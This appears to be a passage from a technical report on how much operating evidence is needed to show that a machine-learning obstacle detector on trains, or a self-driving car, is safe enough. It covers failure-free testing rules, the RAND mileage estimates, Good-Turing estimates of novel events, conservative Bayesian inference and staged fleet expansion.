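The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes involving Level 2 systems in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After Williston, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged.

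Responsibility is still disputed when an owner fails to supervise the system. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and had looked down for a dropped phone.

Regulators also have to decide which systems count as driver assistance and which fall under the rules for autonomous vehicles. Under the 2026 regulations, the California DMV can base this decision on demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. The classification also affects what evidence is available, because a company that tests an autonomous vehicle in California has to report system failures and complete the required test miles.

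Owner-supervised cars cover enormous distances, but their records are hard to use in a safety case. Owners choose when to switch the system on, so the miles probably include a lot of easy driving. Nobody knows what share of dangerous errors the owners catch. Complaints are a poor substitute for logs, and like the trains' logs, they reveal false alarms much better than misses. For example, IEEE Spectrum reports that by May 2022 the US road safety regulator had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no obvious reason.

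### Exposing the public to a trial

Supervised testing puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* accepts this and compares the practice with letting teenagers learn on public roads beside an adult. The comparison is partly reasonable, because society accepts some risk from learners. But a fault in the detector affects 500 trains, rather than the one car affected by a teenager's bad habit. Teenagers also have to go on the road to learn to drive, whereas a developer can find many faults through silent running and staged tests, and so has much less excuse for finding them in traffic.

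The best argument for a trial is that human drivers also make fatal mistakes, so if a safer system is delayed, people will die who could have been saved. This argument works only if the system will be safer, which the trial is meant to find out. It also leaves out who bears the risk. Unlike a passenger, who could choose another train, a track worker can't choose which trains pass. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk* adds legal, regulatory and broader ethical criteria to the technical ones for this kind of decision. For example, a detector that reduced total deaths but increased deaths among track workers would pass a test based on the total, but the railway would still have to justify it to the track workers.

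Developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Koopman told the US Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users. Arizona didn't require an application for tests with an operator in the car when Uber was testing in Tempe. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that the NTSB later recommended that states require one, with a plan for managing risk and operator inattention.

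A railway's plan should also set a condition for stopping the trial. A fleet that meets the 1% target should have about five misses a year, and would have ten or more by chance in only about 3% of years. The railway could therefore agree with the regulator beforehand to suspend the trial at the tenth confirmed miss in a year, even if no one has been hurt.

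## How much operation is enough

A supervised trial needs a rule for when to end. Erskine and Milburn left open how much running is enough and how varied it must be. A standard formula gives the amount, but the railway must decide what it is claiming before using the formula.

### Deciding what to count

The number of operating hours needed depends largely on which event the railway counts, what rate of that event it will accept, how much confidence it requires, and whether it measures the rate per hour, per mile or per encounter.

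The amount of operation needed usually depends most on which event is counted. Missed obstacles are more common than collisions, and collisions are more common than deaths, so a railway can measure a miss rate long before it can measure a death rate. The unit also matters. If one train averages 50 km/h and another 100 km/h, and both fail equally often per hour, the slower train fails twice as often per kilometre. The railway also has to decide which hours to include. Analog Devices warns against confusing calendar time with operating time. If trains spend a fifth of their 5,000 hours a year standing at platforms, only 4,000 of those hours test the detector on the move.

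### The failure-free rule

Let p be the probability of a dangerous failure in any one hour. The chance of running n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

As with the staged tests, setting this to 5% gives the requirement for 95% confidence, which is pn = 3.0. For 99% confidence, setting it to 1% gives pn = 4.6. So:

clean hours needed = 3.0 ÷ p for 95% confidence, or 4.6 ÷ p for 99%

This works only if the failure rate is constant, staff notice every failure, and future service resembles the record, as discussed in the section on non-deterministic systems.

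Ladkin and Littlewood apply the rule to the highest failure rate that each SIL allows. The table adds the hours needed if one failure occurs, and the time the 500 trains, running a combined 2.5 million hours a year, would take to complete the hours needed with no failures.

| Level | Rate to rule out, per hour | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% | Hours with one failure, 95% | Years for a clean record, 95% |
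|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 0.12 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 1.2 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 12 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | 120 |

The 3 million hours for SIL 2 are a tenth of the 30 million that Analog Devices gives, because IEC's own table uses the lowest rate in each SIL's range. Analog Devices suggests this may be because a component is only part of a safety function and should use only about 10% of the permitted failures. That seems too strict for the detector if the brakes and the link to them are far more reliable. If the detector could use 90% of the permitted failures, it would need about 3.3 million clean hours.

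A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing the required hours without a failure. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A railway that plans to pass without a failure therefore needs a detector with a failure rate well below the limit.

### The cost of one failure

If the plan allows one failure, the railway needs the chance of no failures or one failure at rate p:

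e^(−pn) × (1 + pn)

If a system fails at a rate of p per hour, the probability of seeing at most one failure in n hours falls to 5% when pn is 4.74, and to 1% when pn is 6.64. Suppose a railway wants to show with 95% confidence that its detector misses people at a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the detector misses someone after 2.9 million hours, just before the end of the trial. The railway then needs about 1.84 million more hours without a miss, which takes its fleet another nine months. It would need the same total of 4.74 million hours if the miss had come in the first week.

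Before the trial starts, the railway should decide how many failures to allow. If it plans to allow none and extends the trial only after seeing a failure, it gives a bad detector another chance to pass. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test. That chance rises to 7.6% if the railway allows one such extension and 9.4% if it allows two, so the railway can no longer claim 95% confidence in the result.

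All of this assumes that engineers leave the detector alone after the miss, instead of fixing it and restarting the count.

### What "millions of hours" can support

Erskine and Milburn expect their trial to build up "millions of hours" of experience. According to the table, 3 million hours without a dangerous failure would support a claim of at most one such failure per million hours. At that rate, the fleet could still have 2.5 dangerous failures a year.

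Whether that is good enough depends on the target. Zeller's project considered a detector as good as a driver if it missed no more than 1% of obstacles. With one obstacle per 5,000 hours, the rule gives the following:

| Target | Share of obstacles missed | Clean encounters, 95% | Fleet hours | Years for 500 trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a driver | 1% | 300 | 1.5 million | 0.6 |
| Ten times better | 0.1% | 3,000 | 15 million | 6 |
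| A hundred times better | 0.01% | 30,000 | 150 million | 60 |

So "millions of hours" is about right for showing that the detector performs as well as a driver, but far too little for showing the hundredfold improvement that Erskine and Milburn think the public would want. They give both figures in the same paper without comparing them.

### Two papers from 1993

Engineers knew about this limit long before anyone proposed using machine learning to drive trains. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take an average of 114 years.

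Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked for ways around the problem. One was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the trend reached the target, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

Another way to reduce testing was to run several independently written programs and compare their answers, much as Haxthausen and colleagues combine two detection channels. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two programs should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli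 cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A railway would need about as much testing to prove that two channels fail independently at these rates as it hoped to avoid by combining them.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that engineers can test quickly. An obstacle detector may qualify if each encounter counts as one input. At one encounter per 5,000 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour means the detector can miss one obstacle in 20,000. Showing this takes 60,000 encounters without a miss, or 120 years of service for the fleet. In a simulator, at 30 seconds each, they would take 500 hours. Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers often takes longer than running the tests, but checking is easy when the engineers placed the obstacle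 themselves. It is much harder to show that the simulated encounters are like real ones, and a mismatch affecting even one encounter in 20,000 could cause as many misses as the limit permits.

In the other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a period of operation should change an assessor's beliefs. Strigini (2025) summarised the result in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list. For an airliner that must have no more than one accident in a billion hours, the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had.

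A simple version of this reasoning starts with an assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the assessor should give the system a 50% chance of surviving another t hours:

∫ e^(−2pt) dp ÷ ∫ e^(−pt) dp = ½

After 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, the fleet would therefore have an even chance of one in the next 3 million hours, or within about 14 months. An assessor with good earlier evidence could be more optimistic, and the next section covers how to include that evidence.

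### How many miles a car would need

The best-known calculation for cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They compared self-driving cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support three claims at 95% confidence.

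| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row is the failure-free rule again, since 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is 275 million. For the other two rows, enough failures have to happen for someone to estimate the rate. Knowing the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. The formula for the last row is

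miles = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. The value 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.842 gives a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing. Over the required 11 billion miles, such cars would kill about 99 people, compared with about 124 for human drivers. If the cars were only 5% safer, the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles.

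Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, or about 22 million miles a year. The fleet would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion and 518 years to drive 11 billion. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence as well.

"Driving to Safety" treats the human death rate as known and constant, and so understates the mileage required. The American rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car could match the drivers of 1994 and still be worse than those of 2013. The paper's formula is also misleading for much safer cars. For a car with a 90% lower death rate, it gives only 70 million miles, although even a car with no deaths would need 275 million. The formula relies on an approximation that needs about 30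 deaths to be valid, so it can't be used for improvements of more than about 30%.

The results can be roughly compared with rail safety grades. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls numerically in the SIL 2 range. A hundredfold improvement would fall in the range of SIL 4, the strictest grade, and demonstrating it would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Deaths and dangerous failures are different events, but the public's supposed demand for a hundredfold improvement and SIL 4 lead to similarly impossible trials.

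### Whether a larger fleet solves the problem

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will work just as well in driverless cars. Using RAND's graph, he put the required distance at about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

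Judging safety by counting crashes is sensible if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. RAND's figures imply one death per 174 reported crashes for human drivers. If a driverless car crashed half as often but one crash in 80 was fatal, perhaps because it was bad at noticing pedestrians, it would kill more people per mile than human drivers do, even though its crash rate would make it look twice as safe.

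In December 2025, Schneier's blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers* discussed the RAND paper alongside a newspaper article by a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a public health breakthrough. According to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust the Trend Lines* (2025), the neurosurgeon's case rested on roughly 100 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars. Even with no deaths, that distance would only rule out a death rate above 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. It does provide a lot of evidence about crashes and injuries.

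Ladkin then asked the mailing list for comments on the RAND paper, and was disappointed that it cited neither of the 1993 papers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) accepted RAND's arithmetic but called the 400-year figure "just silly", because there was no reason to assume a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Tesla alone had been selling over a million cars a year, though Jones didn't know how many miles they drove autonomously.

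Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether a car is safe enough for mass use to begin, which is a different problem from judging a car already in mass use (quoted in Chambers, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He compared it to aviation, where regulators can see that most large airliners have had few accidents. But when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will be equally safe or will be one of the rare types that kill many people before engineers fix the design.

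Jones is right that the number of years depends on an arbitrary fleet size. But Strigini's point matters more to someone writing a safety case, because a developer can put 100,000 driverless cars on the road only after somebody has accepted that they are safe enough. A railway could have 500 trains under supervision, but it does not have 100,000 to equip.

Jones also objected that the human death rate includes drunk drivers. If sober driving had a death rate 30% lower, showing that a system matches it would take about 390 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Koopman agreed in the same thread that the human rate is hard to pin down, and added that every software update may invalidate the earlier miles. Strigini accepted that the assumptions behind such calculations are normally wrong, but still finds the calculations useful. They can show that a record is too short with every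 mile counted in full, and counting some miles for less would only widen the shortfall.

### The long tail

No number of hours of operation guarantees that a detector has encountered every situation it could face. Many situations are each very rare but together happen quite often, and engineers call these the long tail.

Suppose two railways each have an unusual event once every 10,000 hours. One has only 10 kinds of unusual event, each occurring once per 100,000 hours, while the other has 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per 10 million hours. After 2 million hours, each railway has logged about 200 unusual events. The first railway's log includes each of its 10 kinds about 20 times, and there are almost certainly no others to discover. The second railway's log includes only about 181 of its 1,000 kinds. If its engineers made the detector handle all 181 perfectly, they would have dealt with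 only 18% of future unusual events.

We can distinguish these railways by the number of kinds of event seen exactly once, but not by the total number of events. We would expect no such kinds on the first railway and about 164 on the second.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

The statistician I. J. Good used this idea in a method he published in 1953, building on wartime work by Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

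rate of new kinds per hour ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ hours observed

To see why it works, suppose kind i occurs at a rate of λᵢ per hour. After T hours, the chance of having seen it exactly once is λᵢT × e^(−λᵢT). The chance of not having seen it at all is e^(−λᵢT), and in that case it will still turn up at the rate λᵢ. Adding up over all kinds gives

expected rate of unseen kinds = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢT) = expected number seen once ÷ T

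Nobody needs to know how many kinds exist or how rare they are.

Suppose the fleet has run for 2 million hours and encountered 400 obstacles, and 40 kinds of obstacle appear exactly once in the log. About one in 10 later obstacles should then be of a kind the detector has not encountered in service. That is about one new kind every 50,000 hours, or 50 a year across the 500 trains. The estimate is rough because the count of 40 is partly due to chance and could easily have been 30 or 50.

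It also assumes that the trains keep running in the same conditions. If they move to a new line, the old log can't be used to estimate what is new there. Events should also occur independently. If 10 trains meet the same flood, the log shows 10 floods, so staff should record them as one. Staff also need a source other than the detector, such as the driver's reports, as they do when counting foggy encounters.

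The hardest part is deciding what counts as a kind. If staff log every animal as "animal", they will find few kinds and conclude that nearly every kind has already appeared. If they separate a brown cow lying in the rain from one standing in the rain, almost every event will be unique, and they will estimate that almost every future event will be of a new kind. The best groups are probably based on features that affect how the detector might fail, such as the object's size, its contrast with the background, and whether it moves. Staff should decide on the groups before they look at the log, then repeat the calculation with coarser and finer groups to see how much the estimate changes.

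### From new events to dangerous ones

The Good-Turing estimate gives the rate of new kinds of event, not the rate of harm. A detector trained on cows and horses may well detect its first llama. For the rate of dangerous failures, the railway also needs to know how often the detector misses something new:

dangerous failures per hour from new kinds = rate of new kinds × share of them missed

If a new kind of object appears once every 50,000 hours, a detector that misses 1% of new kinds has 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour from this source. A detector that misses half of them has 10⁻⁵, or 50 times as many. Whether a miss injures anyone depends on what the object is and whether it gets out of the way.

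The railway can learn something about the share missed by checking how the detector handled each kind the first time it appeared. If the detector caught all of the first 300 new kinds, the 95% upper bound on the share missed would be about 1%. But common kinds tend to appear first, and later ones may be stranger and harder to detect.

Without such evidence, the railway would have to wait until new kinds appeared no more than once in 5 million hours. This would keep their contribution below 10⁻⁷ per hour even if the detector missed half of them. If the log still had 40 kinds seen exactly once, reaching that rate would take 200 million hours of operation, or 80 years for the 500 trains.

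## Combining the operating record with earlier evidence

The failure-free rule uses no evidence from before a detector's first hour in service. By then, engineers have already trained the detector, staged tests and run it silently while humans drove, and the railway would not have put it in charge of a train unless somebody thought it was probably good enough. Bayes' theorem lets an assessor combine that earlier belief (the prior) with the operating record to get an updated belief (the posterior).

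In this section, 95% confidence means that the assessor believes there is a 95% probability that the system meets its target. In the previous section, it meant that a system exactly at the limit would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time.

### How a convenient prior misleads

A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could honestly write one down. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that experts find it hard to state even one or two points on this distribution. The common advice is to pick a standard mathematical function instead. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, objects that this asks engineers to "pretend they know more than they do".

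Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a self-driving car's rate of fatal crashes is at most a tenth of the human rate, and represents this belief with an exponential distribution, which has only one parameter. The distribution then gives a 10% chance that the rate is above one tenth of the human rate, a 1% chance that it is above two tenths, a 0.1% chance that it is above three tenths, and so on, down to a one in ten billion chance that the car is worse than a human driver. The assessor is now almost certain that the car is at least as safe as a human driver before it has driven a mile, and the extra confidence comes entirely from the shape of the distribution.

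Priors designed to express ignorance have a milder version of this problem. If the assessor treats all rates as equally likely, the car must drive about 275 million miles without a death before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, the same distance as in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it must drive about 176 million. The choice of prior changes the required distance by about a third because the record contains no deaths, but it would hardly matter if there were hundreds.

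### Deriving the lowest possible confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem because assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

In the simplest form, the assessor has a single belief. With probability t, the failure rate is at most e, which is stricter than the target p. The car then drives n miles without a failure. If its true failure rate is x, the chance of this is (1 − x)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem gives

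confidence that the rate is at most p = A ÷ (A + B)

where A is the probability that the rate is at most p and the n miles are clean, and B is the probability that the rate is above p and the n miles are clean anyway. The confidence is lowest when A is as small as possible and B is as large as possible.

The higher a car's failure rate, the less likely it is to produce a clean record. To make A small, a sceptic therefore puts all of the probability t at the highest rate the belief allows, which is e. To make B large, the sceptic puts the remaining 1 − t at the lowest rate that still breaks the target, which is just above p. Nothing goes between e and p, because any probability there would add to A and take away from B. The lowest possible confidence is therefore

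t(1 − e)ⁿ ÷ [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

So the sceptic assumes that a good car is no better than the assessor claimed, and that a bad car is only just bad. A clean record is least useful for telling these two cars apart.

### How much driving prior confidence saves

In this example, p is the human rate of 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles (counting each death as one crash), e is a tenth of p, and t is 0.9. A car at rate e has a 92% chance of driving 76 million miles without a fatal crash, and a car just above p has a 44% chance. Multiplying these chances by the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.828 and 0.044, so the posterior probability that the car's rate is e is 0.828 ÷ 0.872, or 95%.

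For other values, the distance needed for 95% confidence is approximately

n = ln[19(1 − t) ÷ t] ÷ (p − e)

The table gives the results in millions of clean miles.

| Prior confidence t | e = p/100 | e = p/10 | e = p/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 | 76 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 273 | 300 | 540 |
| 0.1 | 476 | 524 | 943 |

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general theorem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They used e = p/100, so their published results are the 69 and 476 million miles in the first column, which they compared with RAND's 275 million. A strong prior reduces the required driving to a quarter of RAND's figure, while a weak one requires more driving than the failure-free rule. With e = p/10, the break-even point is t = 0.56.

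Once e is well below p, lowering it further hardly reduces the driving required. Going from p/10 to p/100 saves 7 million miles when t is 0.9, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 saves over 200 million. Debate should therefore focus on t, which is also the easiest number to abuse. An assessor who sets t to 0.95 instead of 0.9 needs no driving, because the prior already meets the 95% requirement.

If e equals p, the two powers in the formula are equal and cancel, so the confidence is t ÷ (t + 1 − t) = t, however far the car drives. The sceptic is comparing a car at p with a car just above p, and no driving record can distinguish them. If the claim is stricter than e, the lowest confidence is zero. A developer who wants credit for a prior belief therefore has to aim for, and have evidence of, performance clearly better than the final claim.

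If the assessor is 90% sure (t = 0.9) that the detector misses at most 0.1% of obstacles, 83 encounters without a miss are enough for 95% confidence that it meets the 1% target. The 500 trains would collect these in two months. With t at 0.5, the assessor needs 326 encounters, or about eight months, and with t at 0.1, 569 encounters, or nearly 14 months. The failure-free rule required 300. All of these are feasible, so at this target the railway could collect the longer record and avoid most of the argument about t.

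### What a single failure does

The theorem also covers records with failures, but its results are then much more pessimistic. After a death, the sceptic no longer places the good car at e. The sceptic instead assumes that a good car would be almost perfect, because a death is least likely for such a car. Under that assumption, the death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

A death would reduce confidence to zero without some limit on how safe a car can be. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* assumes that no car can have fewer than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway however good the software is. With that limit, t = 0.9 and e = p/100, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. Under the ordinary rule, it rises from 275 million to 435 million. If the limit were one death per 10¹² miles,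 the requirement after one death would be about 920 million. The mileage required after a death therefore depends heavily on the assumed limit, for which nobody has good data.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many miles a company would need to have driven, after 43 deaths, to claim a fatality rate 20% below the human one. Their method requires 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for the prior that treats all rates as equally likely. They also compare their figure with 4.97 billion from RAND's classical test, but part of that gap arises because RAND tested a weaker claim, that the car is better than a human driver by any margin.

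The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that, like the obstacle detector, can fail through false alarms or misses. If the assessor has set a lower limit only on the total failure rate and the detector then misses an obstacle, the sceptic can argue that a good detector's rare failures would all have been false alarms, so this detector can't be good. Confidence in the detector falls to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it.

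If the log doesn't include the type of each failure, the sceptic can't use this argument, and confidence recovers after a finite number of successes. A railway could therefore get a better result by recording less. Salako and Muhammad warn that calculations from coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor means to be cautious. Recording the type of each failure and justifying a separate lower limit for each type avoids this problem and still allows confidence to recover.

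### How bad the system could be if the claim is wrong

A confidence of 95% leaves a 5% chance that the car misses its target, and the formula doesn't show by how much. It places the rate of a car that misses just above p, where the miss is hardest to detect. The worst-case prior is different for other questions, such as what death rate to expect.

With t = 0.9 and e = p/10, the prior from the derivation would give an expected rate of about 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles after one million clean miles. The real worst case is about 4, nearly four times the human rate. It comes from a prior that puts the remaining 10% of the probability at roughly one death per million miles, a very dangerous rate that would still produce a clean million miles more than a third of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that reusing a worst-case prior for another question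 always errs towards optimism.

Engineers made a similar mistake long before self-driving cars. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the argument that someone who is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 can safely treat it as 1 in 1,000. But if the remaining 1% of belief allows for a system that always fails, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 100, ten times the supposedly cautious figure.

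*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) lets the assessor cap the accident rate that would apply if the safety claim were wrong, since a system that always fails is seldom plausible. Suppose the claim is one accident in a billion demands, the assessor is 99% sure of it, and the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The worst-case risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of this risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so supporting a claim of one in a trillion with the same 99% confidence would barely reduce it.

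In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) therefore recommends backup claims, which limit how unreliable the system can be if the main claim is false. For example, the main claim might be that the detector's miss rate is at most 1%, with 90% confidence. If the detector could miss everything when that claim is false, its worst-case expected miss rate at the start of service is 10.9%. If separate evidence shows that it would still miss at most 20%, the worst-case expected rate falls to 2.9%. A backup claim helps most in the first months, before the operating record has ruled out very high miss rates.

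### Expanding service in stages

A railway can also limit early risk by running only a few trains at first. It then only has to show that the next period will probably pass without a mishap, rather than that the system is safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes airliner certification in this way. Certification requires enough confidence in a new type to cover its first six months, when few aircraft are flying. The operating record from those months then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

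Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how confident a failure-free period can make us about the next one. In their simplest version, the assessor has a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it has faults, its failure rate could be anything, and the method assumes the rate that gives the least confidence in the next period. A very high rate would already have shown up in the record, and a very low one would probably not cause a failure in the next period either, so the worst rate is somewhere in between. The result depends only on P and the length of the next period relative to the past one.

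| Next period as a multiple of clean past operation | P needed for 90% chance of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Suppose a railway has P = 0.9 and wants a 95% chance of a clean next period, so it can plan three times as much operation as it has completed. After a clean first year with 20 trains, it can run 60 in the second year. If that year is also clean, it has 80 clean train-years and can run 240 trains in the third. After a clean third year it has 320 train-years, which is enough to run all 500 trains in the fourth.

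The fleet can't grow arbitrarily fast. In one of the paper's examples, running five vehicles for 24 months gives a margin of 600 vehicle-months. Adding ten vehicles a month would use up this margin in about ten months. Adding only three a month in the first year would make it last over 15 months, which leaves more time to notice a problem.

Most of the confidence in the last row of the table comes from the assessor's prior. To be 95% confident about a period 100 times longer than the record, the assessor needs a prior confidence of about 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that an assessor with strong prior confidence can expect n clean hours to be followed by another 10n. With P = 0.95, the worst-case chance of those 10n clean hours is about 96%, so the testing has raised the assessor's confidence by about one percentage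 point.

A learned detector doesn't fit the simplest version, because nobody believes it has no faults. One that just meets the 1% target would miss about five obstacles a year across the fleet, and in this version a single failure reduces confidence that the detector has no faults to zero. The railway would have to count a rarer event, such as collisions caused by the driving system, and replace "no faults" with a rate too low to matter over the period. Bishop and colleagues do this for test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month. If the assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per km, that rate can be treated as zero for the first 100 vehicle-months, because cars with a rate that low would have at most a 1% chance of an accident in that time.

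They expect staged growth to work over a vehicle's whole life in a simple, protected environment, such as that of a self-driving metro train. For cars on public roads, they support it only for the early period. A train on an open line is as easy to introduce in small numbers as a metro train, but its surroundings are unpredictable, like a car's, so a railway should probably plan to rely on staged growth only for the early period.

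Koopman has objected to staged growth based only on tests and accumulated experience, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. They agree with him that the first users take a greater risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. That judgment depends on the prior being right.

### What could justify prior confidence in a learned driver

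The most direct source for t is the history of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating what fraction of systems that passed the same kind of verification turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, then lowering that figure to be cautious. Railways could attempt this for conventional signalling software, but they have hardly any learned detectors with a long service history.

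Evidence about the development process helps in assessing the code around the network. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) analysed YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and unchecked data that could load the wrong weights into the network. A railway should fix such faults, but a program without them can still fail to detect a person in fog. For the network itself, researchers have methods for proving that its answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. Bloomfield and colleagues put little confidence in these methods, partly because nobody can list all the images the network will receive.

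Extreme tests are more relevant. Suppose the detector passes 3,000 hidden staged encounters, and the assessor accepts this as 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.1% on encounters like those. If the assessor is only 80% sure that the staged encounters resemble real ones, and gives the tests no weight if they don't, t is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The detector then needs about 198 clean encounters in service. Staging another 30,000 tests could not raise t above 0.8, but better evidence that the tests are realistic could. The assessor must also avoid counting the same tests in both t and n.

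An independent guard gives the best grounds for a high t when it is simple enough to verify by conventional means, as the train protection system for overspeed is. Guarding against missed obstacles is harder, and Henon's check for two parallel rails is an attempt to keep that task simple. Strigini warns that a guard is less likely to be perfect in a more complex environment, and that its value depends on which errors the main system makes. For example, if an AI makes 100 dangerous errors and the guard catches 99, one gets through. If retraining then removes 90 of the errors that the guard was catching, the AI makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, but the train is no safer because one still gets through.

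The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain combined several of these sources. The station's software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report that a review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted that figure on the basis of the development process and analysis of the code, and extensive representative testing later supported it. A railway could also lower the claim for the uncertain part of its system, but it couldn't analyse a neural network the way Sizewell's engineers analysed their code.

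Someone still has to turn this evidence into a value for t. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for questioning experts, such as those used in the US nuclear risk study NUREG-1150. These methods make the judgement easier to inspect and less prone to bias, but they can't establish a "correct" t. If experts can defend values from 0.5 to 0.9, the assessor should repeat the calculation across that range and check whether the conclusion still holds.

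### Whether assurance requires understanding the design

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can justify a high t for a learned component. Since testing can't establish the failure rates that aviation requires, engineers rely on a near-complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong. This understanding gives them strong confidence that the system contains few or no faults, and testing then adds to that confidence. Because a neural network's inner workings are opaque, Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present.

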